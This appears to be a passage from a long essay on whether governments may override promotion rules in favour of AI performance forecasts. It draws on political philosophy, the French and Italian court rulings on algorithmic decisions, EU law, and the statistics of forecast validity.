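Kirby argues that Raz's writings support both answers to whether the subject's belief is necessary, and that Raz needs both. He needs belief to be necessary for obeying an authority to be compatible with acting on one's own judgement, but unnecessary to defend a government that promotes the good among citizens who disagree about what is good. A defender of forecasts has a practical reason to keep the belief condition. Without it, a commission would have been wrong to ignore an accurate model even when nobody had any grounds for trusting it, which gives no guidance to a commission deciding today.

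### The same argument about public policy

The argument from results is often stronger for public policy than for promotions, because many official rules are cruder than an examination. In *What Is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022), Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang describe how American agencies decide who gets housing vouchers and how much money schools receive. Officials choose which attributes earn priority, turn continuous measures into categories, such as income below a threshold, and then decide by hand how much priority each category gets. A household just above the threshold can lose out to one just below it, while two households with very different needs get the same treatment. Johnson and Zhang argue that an algorithm should be compared with this method, which it would replace, and that researchers have neglected both the drawbacks of such categories and the chance that predictions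 could reduce inequality.

Seniority points have a similar fault, since they reward ten good years and ten idle ones equally. But legislators may choose a crude category deliberately. For example, an agency that gives veterans priority may not be trying to estimate need at all.

Economists have tried to say exactly when a policy problem calls for a forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast two people facing a drought or a cloudy sky. One is wondering whether to pay for a rain dance, and has to know whether dancing causes rain. The other is wondering whether to take an umbrella, and only has to know whether it will rain. If *x* is the decision, *y* the uncertain outcome and *π* the payoff, then

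d*π*/d*x* = ∂*π*/∂*x* + (∂*π*/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*x*)

The term before the plus sign is the direct value of the decision, which depends on *y*, as the value of an umbrella depends on the weather. Calculating it requires predicting *y*. The term after the plus sign is the value the decision produces by changing *y*, and calculating it requires knowledge of causes. That term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. One of their real cases is hip and knee replacement. The surgery does little good for patients who will die before they recover from it, so doctors who could predict those deaths could spare people a painful and useless procedure. Choosing teachers is also partly a prediction problem, in their view.

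Choosing one captain from the current list is close to a pure prediction problem. Choosing a permanent selection method is different because the method changes the candidates. If the examination tests hydraulics, firefighters who want promotion learn hydraulics, including those who never get it. A forecast based on career records gives them no reason to, and a study of past captains would not reveal the loss because all of them took the examination. So an accurate forecast can justify a single promotion without justifying the use of forecasts for every promotion.

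The policy argument also has a moral version. Under Brennan's competence principle, from *Against Democracy* (2016), it is presumptively unjust to take people's liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through incompetent decisions, and officials should presumptively replace an incompetent method with a competent one. One could easily extend this principle to say that officials owe the public the best available methods as well as their best efforts, and must consult an AI system once someone has proved it better and ethically sound.

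That duty is real but modest. The commission would fulfil it by reading the forecast, taking it seriously and then appointing the first candidate. Brennan's principle does not support a stronger duty, since it condemns incompetent methods and a decent examination is not one. It is also hard to prove that the AI chooses better, because nobody observes what would have happened under the policy that a government rejected. A defender can answer that this also prevents anyone from showing that the AI's choice did harm. But the duty to consult the AI begins only once it has been proved better.

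### From lot-chosen legislatures to an AI that makes policy

Other critics of elections argue from results, and their argument applies to AI more than they intended. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposes replacing elected legislatures with groups of about 300 people chosen by lot. Each group would be responsible for a single subject, such as agriculture, and its members would serve staggered three-year terms. Guerrero expects these groups to respond better to public opinion and to govern better, partly because a lobby gains little by buying a member who has a small say over one subject for three years.

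Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, grants all this and imagines an AI called Landru that draws on surveys and social media to propose policies that people generally agree are far better than the politicians' own. Politicians start adopting its proposals. Eventually one departs from its guidance, with bad consequences, and citizens vote in a referendum to let Landru decide everything. Landru could adjust policy at any moment, weigh everyone's views equally and cost less than a legislature. If responsiveness and good government are all that matter in choosing how to make laws, then a country with such a machine ought to use it. The same reasoning applies to rule by experts when its defenders appeal only to the quality of the decisions.

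Slater rejects the starting point because Slater thinks those two values leave out authorisation, though Guerrero never says they are the only ones. If an assistant orders furniture without asking, the employer has a complaint even if they would have ordered the same furniture. Slater traces this complaint to autonomy, which on the account Slater favours requires people, and by extension societies, to be responsible for the shape of their lives. A vote every few decades to keep Landru would not be enough. The public needs a regular say and must know the reasons for a policy, so it cannot authorise the proposals of a system that nobody can explain.

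A defender of deference can accept most of this and still use forecasts. Slater allows an AI to draft policies that people then vote on after seeing the reasons for them. The argument excludes the fire commission's override because neither the residents nor their representatives authorised it. Slater extends the point to organisations that use algorithms for hiring. If nobody in the organisation knowingly made a hiring decision, it is doubtful how far the decision is the organisation's own.

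### Whether people want influence or results

If people wanted a say only as a way of getting good results, Slater's objection would matter much less in practice. The tax experiment that Engel ran with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale is some evidence that they do. The researchers chose the ten organisations so that most of the student participants would support some but not all of them. As alternatives to the random draw, they offered three kinds of vote, in which the tax went to the most popular organisation, was shared among the three most popular, or was divided so that an organisation's share grew with its votes. Participants paid more for the systems that gave them more influence, but Engel concludes that they used input legitimacy as "a technology to achieve output legitimacy", buying influence mostly to steer the money where they wanted it.

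If that is right, a forecast that directed the money equally well might have satisfied them without a vote. But the experiment compared voting only with chance, which nobody would expect to serve their wishes, so the result cannot show that people would give up a vote for something that serves them well.

Engel is also more favourable to the argument from results than Weber was. Engel describes Weber's rational source of legitimacy as government's ability to solve social problems. On that reading, a commission that broke the promotion law to find better captains would strengthen its legal-rational authority. But Weber's definition rests on belief in the legality of enacted rules and does not mention solving problems. Weber allowed that a group may adopt a rule because it is expedient, so problem-solving can explain why people enact rules, but the rules remain the ground of obedience. Engel's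 description is much closer to Scharpf's output legitimacy, although Engel's paper at one point assigns problem-solving to input legitimacy.

Engel himself points out that good government and perceived legitimacy do not match exactly, partly because the public may not notice what government does well. This is a particular problem for selection, because residents can see when a captain handles a fire badly but not that a different captain would have handled it worse. When a commission breaks a rule to get better results, the public can see the harm of breaking it but mostly cannot see the benefit.

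### Giving the forecast weight instead of obeying it

Himma (2007) argues in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* that Raz infers binding authority too quickly from good advice. He says that if a person can get the benefits of an expert's directives by giving them great weight, self-interest favours doing that and keeping the freedom to decide otherwise. Cancer patients who read the latest research before accepting their doctors' advice do roughly this. The commission could likewise give the forecast great weight and still reject it.

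Himma allows exceptions. It may be rational to obey outright if the expert is infallible and sincere, or if the person has no competence in the matter. It may also be rational when the gap in ability is so large that second-guessing the expert is more likely to introduce a mistake than to catch one. Himma says that how often this happens is an empirical question.

The best reply is that commissioners who cannot tell good reasons for rejecting the forecast from bad ones will do worse by weighing it than by following it. This reply is stronger for officials than for patients. Himma's argument depends on the value to people of running their own lives, and patients who reject good advice mostly hurt themselves, whereas commissioners who do so hurt the town and have no right to exercise personal judgement at residents' expense. But this shows only that commissioners have no claim to discretion,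 not that they should follow the forecast, since officials without discretion could just as well follow the list.

### Deciding together and deciding well

Hershovitz objects that Raz's thesis ignores how an authority reaches its decisions. People rightly don't care how their guitar teacher learned to teach, provided that they improve, but they do care how governments decide. They object to decisions made behind closed doors, even good ones, because secrecy denies them the chance to influence decisions about their own lives. In a democracy, Hershovitz argues, law is how people bind themselves, and "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right".

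A follower of Raz might answer the objection by saying that if people have reason to comply with fair procedures, complying helps them act on their reasons, so the normal justification thesis already covers procedure. Hershovitz replies that this would make the thesis empty, since it would agree with whatever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true. It is also a misreading of the thesis, which concerns reasons that bear on the matter a directive addresses. A directive about medicines must help people choose medicines well, and whether they chose in the right way is a separate question.

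Raz answered a related complaint, that the service conception overlooks a special bond that legitimate government needs with the people it governs. He considered whether consent or membership of a community could create such a bond. Elsewhere he accepted that participation is valuable in itself and may justify "some shortfall in other dimensions of performance", but insisted that a democracy's legitimacy depends on sound decisions. Hershovitz would tolerate more shortfall than Raz, but not without limit. A fair procedure that kept producing disasters might undermine the values that made people want it.

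So the two differ about how much performance a society should give up for a fair procedure, and the defender's best reply is to focus on the amount. If following the list gives the town a slightly less gifted captain, Hershovitz has the better argument. If it regularly puts dangerous people in command, even he might agree to depart from it. The defender can add that a fire commission is not an assembly of citizens, and that residents never chose captains together. They did choose the promotion law together, through their legislators. Hershovitz's argument therefore supports holding the commission to the law, but it doesn't favor an examination over any other method that a legislature might enact.

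### Obeying experts and appointing them

The most damaging of these objections to rule by experts is the non-compensation argument, which holds that citizens who disagree will have reason to obey different experts. *Authority and Expertise* explains why the disagreement goes so deep. I can judge a shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because judging shoes and making them take different skills. But people can assess someone else's moral judgement only by using their own, so those with different values will pick out different experts.

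People might all follow some visible marker of expertise without knowing why it works. But if the marker brings power, some people will seek it without acquiring the expertise, and followers who don't know what it stands for can't notice when it stops indicating expertise. A commission that trusts any model with an official certificate runs the same risk, since suppliers will work on getting the certificate.

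The defender's best reply comes from the same paper, which distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from giving experts an office that people already have reason to obey. The objection applies to the first. If firefighters obey whoever is captain because a crew needs one commander, they benefit from having a more reliable captain even if they can't tell that this one is more reliable. Those who can tell have some reason to appoint that person. On this account, an accurate forecast may help in choosing captains even though neither the forecast nor whoever built it has any authority over firefighters.

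The paper limits this argument in two ways. First, people who write lasting rules should be warier than people filling a post for a few years, because the qualities that make an office-holder reliable may change along with the problems. Second, reliability that subjects cannot see helps only while the office keeps its authority, so protecting that authority should have some practical priority over choosing better office-holders. If firefighters obey the captain partly because captains come from the list, an override weakens the authority that a better captain would need.

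## The argument that rules can authorise the forecast

A town that wants the better captain can change its promotion law before the next vacancy. Suppose the legislature replaces the list with a statute requiring the commission to appoint the eligible candidate whom a specified model rates highest. If that is the person who came fourth on the old list, that person gets the post under the rule in force, and nobody else has a legal claim to it. This captain has legal authority in Weber's sense as fully as earlier captains did, because such authority depends on whether the rules were legally enacted and very little on their content. On this intermediate view, an ad hoc override damages legitimacy because officials set aside a rule they had no power to change. The remedy is to let the people who do have that power decide whether to use forecasts.

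In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt give this view a philosophical basis. They take from Seth Lazar three questions about any power: who holds it, how they use it, and for what ends. Accuracy concerns only how someone uses power, so it cannot settle who may decide, as in Estlund's objection to the expert. They think the most promising answer to the first question is democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over the grant of power. Consent is a poor basis because many people have no reasonable alternative, as when a firefighter can be promoted only in the department where they work.

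Legislators would not need to understand the model. Stone and Mittelstadt draw a comparison with insurance, where the state decides who may sell policies, how much capital insurers must hold and what discrimination is unlawful, but lets insurers set the premiums. A promotion statute could likewise specify what the model predicts and which records it may use, and leave the estimation to statisticians.

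Existing rules may also not be enough to authorise the forecast. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that an institution needs no new authorisation for powers it already holds legitimately, but they think automation often creates new powers. Their example is COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that American courts use in deciding whom to detain before trial. It gave its maker, Northpointe, influence over detention that had belonged to the state. A supplier that chooses what the AI predicts for a fire department gains similar influence over who commands, even if nobody doubts the commission's authority.

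### What the rule must contain

Supporters of this view set five main conditions between them.

1. A legislature, or an agency acting within powers that a legislature gave it, adopts the rule before anyone competes under it.
2. Officials publish the criteria, including what the model predicts and which records it uses.
3. Officials give the people affected reasons that they can understand.
4. Anyone affected can appeal to a reviewer who is free to reject the forecast.
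5. A named official answers for the decision and is able to check it.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defends versions of the first four as ways to earn perceived legitimacy. Under Abiri's proposal, a body that people already recognise as authoritative would set the rules, and reviewers could correct the rule as well as the individual result. Where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri would accept substitutes, such as a public statement of what the system is for and a short letter of reasons. These might reassure the public without giving the first candidate an individual explanation.

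Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that the responsible party has to be a person. Bureaucracies hold officials to account partly through sanctions, which work because people reliably care about losing rank, income or liberty. A developer can make a system respond to penalties, but can remove that response just as easily. When officials pass blame to a model, it disappears into what they call an "ethics sink". Schmitz and Bryson want lines of responsibility to run through people, all the way up to elected representatives.

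French law combines most of these conditions. In 2018 legislators widened the cases in which public bodies may make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm. Opponents objected that officials would give up judging individual cases and that self-learning systems could rewrite their own rules. The Conseil constitutionnel (2018), which reviews French statutes, upheld the provision because officials must define the rules and criteria in advance and may apply only the law in force. Each decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the person affected can ask for the algorithm's main characteristics. If the agency cannot disclose how the algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. Officials hearing an internal appeal may not rely on it alone, and a judge can demand details of the algorithm. Decisions made solely by algorithm also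 cannot use sensitive data, including health records and trade union membership, which would matter to firefighters.

The Conseil attached these safeguards to decisions that are based solely on an algorithm. An agency could therefore avoid some of them by adding an official who approves whatever the algorithm produces.

### The Italian teachers

Italian judges applied similar conditions to a selection system that had already gone wrong. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used algorithms to place teachers in posts around the country. The law required it to meet teachers' preferences in order of merit. Monterossi's *Algorithmic Decisions and Transparency* describes how the system sent top-ranked teachers far from their home provinces, to teach subjects and age groups they had not requested, while lower-ranked teachers got the posts they wanted. AlgorithmWatch's *Italy* reports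 that the system wrongly placed thousands of teachers in 2016 and is no longer in use.

In April 2019 the Consiglio di Stato (Council of State), Italy's highest administrative court, found the results of one such procedure illogical and irrational, and held that the teachers should get posts according to the ranking. But it also encouraged public bodies to automate standardised procedures, because software is fast and reduces the risk of negligence or malice by officials. According to MediaLaws, the court's rulings that year reversed earlier case law. The court required that people be able to know the algorithm's rule and that judges be able to review it fully.

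The regional court for Lazio had wanted a human official in charge throughout. As Monterossi explains, the April ruling moved the human contribution to the design stage, where people must write a rule that settles every case, however improbable, and then keep testing it.

The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) went further than the court's April ruling, which had relied on proven breaches of particular laws. This time the judges held that the impossibility of understanding the procedure was enough to invalidate it. The ministry had moved teachers to distant provinces although there were vacancies in the ones they had chosen. Nobody could work out why teachers with a given place in the ranking had not got what they could legitimately expect. The ministry argued that the algorithm merely put its directives into mathematical form. The judges replied that the ministry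 had assumed the program matched the law when it needed to prove this.

The December ruling also held that people must be able to know who made the algorithm, how they developed it, what priorities it applies and which data it treats as relevant. The administration must accompany the technical formula with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule. Commercial secrecy does not justify withholding this information, because a company that provides tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. Other countries protect suppliers more. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a comparative study of a hypothetical dispute, notes that Austrian authorities may withhold source code to protect trade secrets even when it is in the court file.

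These rulings are strong evidence that a court can enforce the conditions, but weaker evidence that a forecast could meet them. The ministry's program was meant to code an existing rule, so the judges could compare its results with the ranking, whereas they would have no such list to check a forecast against. The December ruling holds that algorithms are not limited in principle to decisions that the law fully determines, and that discretionary decisions, especially technical ones, could benefit too. But a model that nobody can restate as a legal rule fails the same ruling's test of transparency. A short formula could probably pass that test, while a model with thousands of parameters probably could not.

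Later judges have continued to press for reasons. Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples, Sec. III* summarises a 2022 case in which an agency recalculated a farm subsidy by algorithm and demanded some of the money back. The court held that using an algorithm can never reduce the protection that Italy's administrative procedure law guarantees.

### Choosing means and setting goals

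A statute could meet all five conditions and still delegate a decision that legislators should make themselves. Political scientists have proposed a limit that separates choosing the means to a goal from setting the goal. A model can help choose the means when the goal is clear and stable and there are many similar past cases to learn from. It cannot set the goal, because citizens disagree about goals and past records contain no correct answer for it to learn.

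Choosing a contractor often fits these requirements best. A roads authority can define a good contract by cost, delay and defects, and may have hundreds of finished contracts to learn from. But procurement laws often have other aims, such as giving small firms a fair chance, and a model that predicted only cost and delay would leave these out.

This argument fits the choice of a fire captain less well. Most people in the town want fires put out and crews brought home safely, but these aims can conflict, and performance ratings may capture neither. If legislators enact "the best candidate according to the model" without saying what the model should predict, they leave its supplier to decide what makes a good captain. If they name the outcome and say which considerations override it, they are using the model to choose a means to a goal they have set. A small town also needs other departments'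 records for its forecasts, and those departments may face different kinds of fire.

The choice of a head of government falls outside the limit. Voters disagree about what a government should achieve, and an election settles the matter for a few years. A forecast of economic growth under each candidate would be useful, but some voters would care more about other things. There are also few past cases, and their circumstances differed. A country could still amend its constitution to appoint the candidate with the best forecast, and the appointment would have legal authority in Weber's sense. But the amendment would take away the vote in which citizens revise the country's goals. The intermediate view therefore needs a limit on what a rule may delegate, as well as legality.

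### Whether a trained model is a rule

Neo-republican philosophers define freedom as non-domination. On their account, people are unfree if somebody has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person never abuses it. Hans de Zwart, in *AI Prediction as Domination in Public Institutions*, argues on these grounds that public bodies should prefer explicit rules to predictive optimisation, particularly when the stakes are high. He argues that the people subject to a machine-learning model cannot share an understanding of why it makes its decisions or meaningfully contest them, and that such models turn political questions into technical ones.

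Writing the model into the rules does not remove this difficulty. "Appoint whoever the model rates highest" is a public rule, but it gives a firefighter almost no idea how to earn promotion. Candidates could once check their own points, but under this rule they could check only whether the commission had read the model's ranking correctly.

Existing procedures are not fully knowable either, since nobody can state in advance the rule an interviewer will apply. The objection is still stronger against a model, because a candidate can ask an interviewer to defend a mark and the interview is only part of the total mark.

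A better answer is to use a simpler model. De Zwart sees promise in research on reducing complex models to simple rules, but warns that even rule-based algorithms may fall short of what democratic legitimacy requires. Suppose statisticians could reduce the commission's model to points for five items and it still worked almost as well. Legislators could then enact the points, and the forecast would become research behind an ordinary promotion list. The objection has its full force only where a complex model predicts much better than a simple one, so its practical importance depends on how often that happens.

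### When the model changes

Another problem for authorisation is that a model can change after legislators approve it. If the supplier retrains it on new records the next year, the statute stays the same, but a year of service may count for half as much. Abiri, drawing on the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, describes this as rulemaking by model iteration, which takes the place of public comment. Legislators often enact rules whose results change with new data, such as pensions that rise with inflation, but those rules keep the same formula, whereas retraining changes it.

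The Conseil constitutionnel dealt with part of this problem by ruling that a public body may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the official body responsible for it controls and validates the changes. That body must also understand the system well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. These requirements prevent a model from drifting unnoticed. But an agency that validates a retrained model still changes the criteria itself, without going back to the legislature.

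A stricter statute could freeze one version of the model for each competition and require the agency to give notice and invite comment before adopting a new version, as it would for a new regulation. Abiri's stable change logs would help candidates see what had changed. A frozen model becomes less accurate as the job changes. Examination syllabuses also go out of date, and departments accept this because candidates need time to prepare. The more often a model needs retraining to stay accurate, the harder it is to authorise in this way.

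### When approval becomes routine

The condition that a person must answer for each decision is easy to meet on paper. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese imperial history to show how an official can keep the right to decide after losing the ability to do so. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors sent urgent military orders through palace eunuchs because the regular civil service was slow. The eunuchs began as messengers but gradually gained the power to prioritise some reports and delay others. The emperor still made the final decisions, but the eunuchs selected which matters reached him.

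Niu expects something similar wherever AI systems rank the options and draft the papers, because approving a draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. In the fire commission, the model would supply the ranking and perhaps the written reasons, and the commissioners would sign. They would have stopped exercising judgement without deciding to, and without any change in the statute.

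The evidence that this happens is still thin. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu reads this as consistent with governments absorbing failures internally. But capable governments may actually have fewer failures, and the comparison does not measure how officials treat recommendations. Schmitz and Bryson rely on research that is more directly about individual officials. It finds that many users, including some bureaucrats, trust AI output indiscriminately. They also cite Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

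Schmitz and Bryson's answer is to use AI only where officials can verify that it is working. They do not think this requires understanding the model's internals. If a system highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. This answer is harder to apply to performance forecasts, because commissioners cannot look at a candidate and see whether a prediction about the next three years is correct. They can at most check the model's record over many past appointments, so approving an individual forecast adds little unless they have information about the candidate that the model lacks.

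Niu would slow approval down and record which evidence the officials saw, which options the system offered them, and what happened when they disagreed. A commission could also assess the candidates before it sees the forecast. But giving commissioners real freedom to reject the forecast restores the discretion that a fixed rule was supposed to limit. Legislators could reduce this conflict by limiting the grounds for rejection, as the Illinois statute does for passing over the first name on a list.

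### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. The French statute is an example of the last exception, which is close to the authorisation argument. The Consiglio di Stato interpreted the article as requiring a human contribution that can check, confirm or reject the automated result. Having a person sign the decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it.

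The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on how risky a system is. Its high-risk category includes systems that employers use to recruit or promote people, and some that schools and universities use for admissions and grading. Suppliers will have to document these systems, build in logging, and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to assign competent overseers, and inform workers and their representatives before using such a system. The overseers must be able to disregard the system's output and to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it.

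None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers AI used in employment and education. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) attributes the delay to the need for technical standards and support measures to be in place first.

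Until then, a firefighter in the EU who wants to challenge a forecast must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law. A construction company that loses a public contract because of a forecast has less protection, because the GDPR covers only individuals and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include evaluating bids.

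## How well performance can be predicted

Even when a legislature authorises the use of forecasts, they are worth using only if they lead to better choices than the list does. Overriding the list without that authority requires even better forecasts, because the improvement must also make up for breaking a rule. The usual measure of forecast quality is forecast validity, the correlation between forecasts and later performance, which runs from 0 for a useless forecast to 1 for a perfect one.

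### What a given validity is worth

Suppose that forecasts and performance both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and count each in standard deviations above or below the average of the pool. About two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. With validity *r*, a candidate's performance is

performance = *r* × forecast + everything the forecast missed

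and the second part averages zero. So a candidate whose forecast is one standard deviation above average will, on average, perform *r* standard deviations above average.

In a large pool, the forecasts of the top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing those people therefore raises average performance by 1.40 × *r* standard deviations, where *r* is the validity of the forecasts. The gain is 0.42 standard deviations at a validity of 0.3 and 0.70 at 0.5. The average person chosen would outperform about 66% of the pool at a validity of 0.3 and 76% at 0.5.

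These gains are measured against choosing at random, but the commission already has a list that predicts performance to some extent. If it picks the top-ranked of six candidates, a forecast with a validity of 0.5 yields a captain who is on average 0.63 standard deviations better than the typical candidate, and a list with a validity of 0.4 yields one who is 0.51 better. Replacing the list with the forecast gains about an eighth of a standard deviation. A city that appoints hundreds of officers might well want that gain, since errors in individual cases average out, but a town making one appointment would never notice it.

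Single appointments are much less certain than averages suggest. Suppose that a forecast of validity 0.5 puts the fourth candidate's expected performance half a standard deviation above the first's, which takes a gap of a full standard deviation between their forecasts. The forecast accounts for a quarter of the variation in performance (0.5²), so each candidate's actual performance varies around the expected level with a standard deviation of √0.75, or 0.87. The difference between two candidates varies √2 times as much, or 1.22. The favourite therefore does better with probability

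Φ(0.5 / 1.22) ≈ 0.66

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. A commission that overrode the list on this forecast would get the worse captain about one time in three.

Even 66% is too high if the model ignored the marks and years of service behind the list, because the first candidate's place on the list is also evidence of future performance. Suppose the list has a validity of 0.4 and is unrelated to the forecast, and the first candidate leads the fourth by one standard deviation on the list but trails by one on the forecast. The fourth candidate's expected advantage then shrinks to 0.1 standard deviations, and the chance that the fourth candidate performs better falls to about 54%. If the model already took marks and years of service into account, the 66% estimate still holds.

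A forecast of the same quality is more useful for warning of poor performance. A candidate whose expected performance is half a standard deviation below average has about an 18% chance of ending up in the worst tenth of the pool, compared with 2% for someone half a standard deviation above. This matters if a commission may set a rule aside only to keep out dangerous captains. But more than four in five candidates with the lower forecast would not be in the worst tenth, so a commission that excluded them all would mostly exclude people who would have done adequately.

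### Why validity is hard to measure

A department sees how people perform as captains only if it promotes them, which distorts its estimate of how well forecasts predict performance, even when everyone acts properly. If forecasts correlate with performance at 0.5 across the whole pool and the department promotes the top fifth, the correlation among the new captains is only about 0.26, because they all have high forecasts and differ mainly in ways the forecasts missed. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how the department chose, but not if it passed people over for reasons nobody recorded. Small samples add more uncertainty. If a town has promoted twenty captains and finds a correlation of 0.5, it can conclude only that the true figure probably lies between 0.07 and 0.77.

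Past decisions can also hide what would have happened without them. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital model that predicted asthma patients were unlikely to need readmission, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care and the extra care kept them well. Similarly, if a fire department gives its weakest new captains an experienced deputy, its records could show those captains doing well.

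Any estimate also applies only to the outcome the model predicts. In hiring, according to Wang and colleagues, that outcome may be sales for a sales representative, a year's retention for a flight attendant or client ratings for a tutor. A salesperson can close many deals while being rude to customers and useless to colleagues. If a model predicts superiors' ratings of captains with a validity of 0.5, and those ratings correlate at 0.6 with how well the captains command, then the model's validity for command is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. This assumes its predictions are related to command only through the ratings. Choosing the top fifth of candidates would then raise average command performance by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 if the validity for command were 0.5.

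Candidates also change their behavior once they know a forecast will be used. Applicants who expect software to read their CVs fill them with words from the job advertisement, and some borrowers take out shop credit cards they don't need to raise their credit scores. Past captains weren't selected by forecast, so a validity measured on them may not hold for candidates who know which records count. Candidates who understand the system best also gain an advantage unrelated to firefighting.

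A small town has to rely on its supplier's figures, and such figures have a mixed record. Suppliers often report an AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is no better than chance). For HireVue, a company that assesses job applicants, Wang and colleagues cite AUCs between 0.68 and 0.81. If half of employees count as successes, this corresponds to a validity of very roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though HireVue's models learn from people its clients have already hired. Epic, a healthcare software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63.

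### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues go further than saying that validity is hard to measure, and argue that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate". They use "predictive optimisation" only for decisions about individuals. The term covers a model that predicts each college applicant's first-year marks, but not a forecast about a policy or a model that ranks whole high schools.

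The researchers read 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, and found 47 possible cases. They narrowed these to eight that were consequential, widespread and well enough documented to criticise. Besides COMPAS and HireVue, the eight include a county's tool for deciding which families to investigate for child maltreatment and a lender's model for predicting who will repay. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, they chose seven objections from more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems. They then checked every objection against every case and found concrete or partial evidence in all 56 combinations.

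The result is weaker than it sounds. Evidence counted as partial includes the authors' own reasoning and findings from similar systems. For HireVue, the case closest to promotion, the evidence is concrete for three objections and partial for four. For a life-insurance model, it is partial for all seven. The authors reasonably say that gaps in the evidence are often due to developers' secrecy, but this means a reader cannot tell a weak objection from an undocumented one. Searching news stories about algorithms probably also turns up more failures than successes.

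Their opening example is an invented American state, West Dakota, that abolishes the minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and a statistical evaluation of their risk of an accident in the next year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10% more teenagers with licences. Accidents fall at first, but the model relies on neighbourhood and wealth, so families move to improve their scores. Its records contain no drivers under 16 and use speeding offences as a stand-in for accidents, so it works less well than planned. Parents can no longer plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who pass assume they are safe and drive less carefully, while those who fail are bullied and have no explanation on which to base an appeal.

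Nobody has run this scheme, so the example is evidence of what could go wrong but not of how often it would. An age limit is a crude predictor of accidents, but every family knows years ahead when it will be met. A better predictor can take away that advance knowledge, and accuracy figures don't measure the loss.

The authors adopt no theory of legitimacy. They argue that a system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise, because the public went along with it on that basis. Developers, in their view, should have to prove that it does. This uses the argument from results against forecasting. A system that performed as promised would rebut the presumption against it, but Weber's objection to an override would still stand.

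They would demand more proof from public bodies than from companies, and more where the consequences are severe or people have nowhere else to go. They would also demand more for burdens, such as detention, than for opportunities. A promotion is an opportunity, which calls for less proof, but a public body controls it and no other department offers the same post, which calls for more.

### What a perfect forecast would leave unsolved

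Some of the seven objections would disappear if a model predicted its target without error, but others have nothing to do with error.

| Objection | Example from Wang and colleagues | Would it survive a perfect forecast of the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Higher bail, set because of a predicted risk, can make reoffending more likely | Yes |
| The target is not the quality wanted | A tool for finding patients with great medical needs predicts their healthcare costs, which also depend on access to care | Yes |
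| The training data do not match the place of use | Some American courts use a risk score although violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in its training data | No |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which had access to 137 | No |
| Accuracy differs between groups | When groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally reliable for both cannot wrongly flag the same share of each | Partly |
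| People cannot contest the result | Defendants cannot correct the information about them that COMPAS uses | Mostly |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age | Partly |

A perfect forecast makes no mistakes, so it cannot make more of them about one group than another. It would still pass on any earlier injustice that made one group perform worse. It could also be gamed. Candidates could not fool a perfect forecast of ratings, but they could spend their careers pleasing whoever gives the ratings, and it would correctly predict high ratings for them. The proposed kidney score, which was never adopted, would also have rewarded gaming, since patients who neglected their kidneys really would have needed transplants sooner.

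A candidate for captain would have no factual error to correct in a perfect forecast of ratings, but could still object that ratings are the wrong test. To do so, the candidate would need to know what the model predicts and why it matters. Engineers cannot settle what to predict or how to handle objections by improving the model, but legislators can settle both in a statute, which gives some support to the intermediate position.

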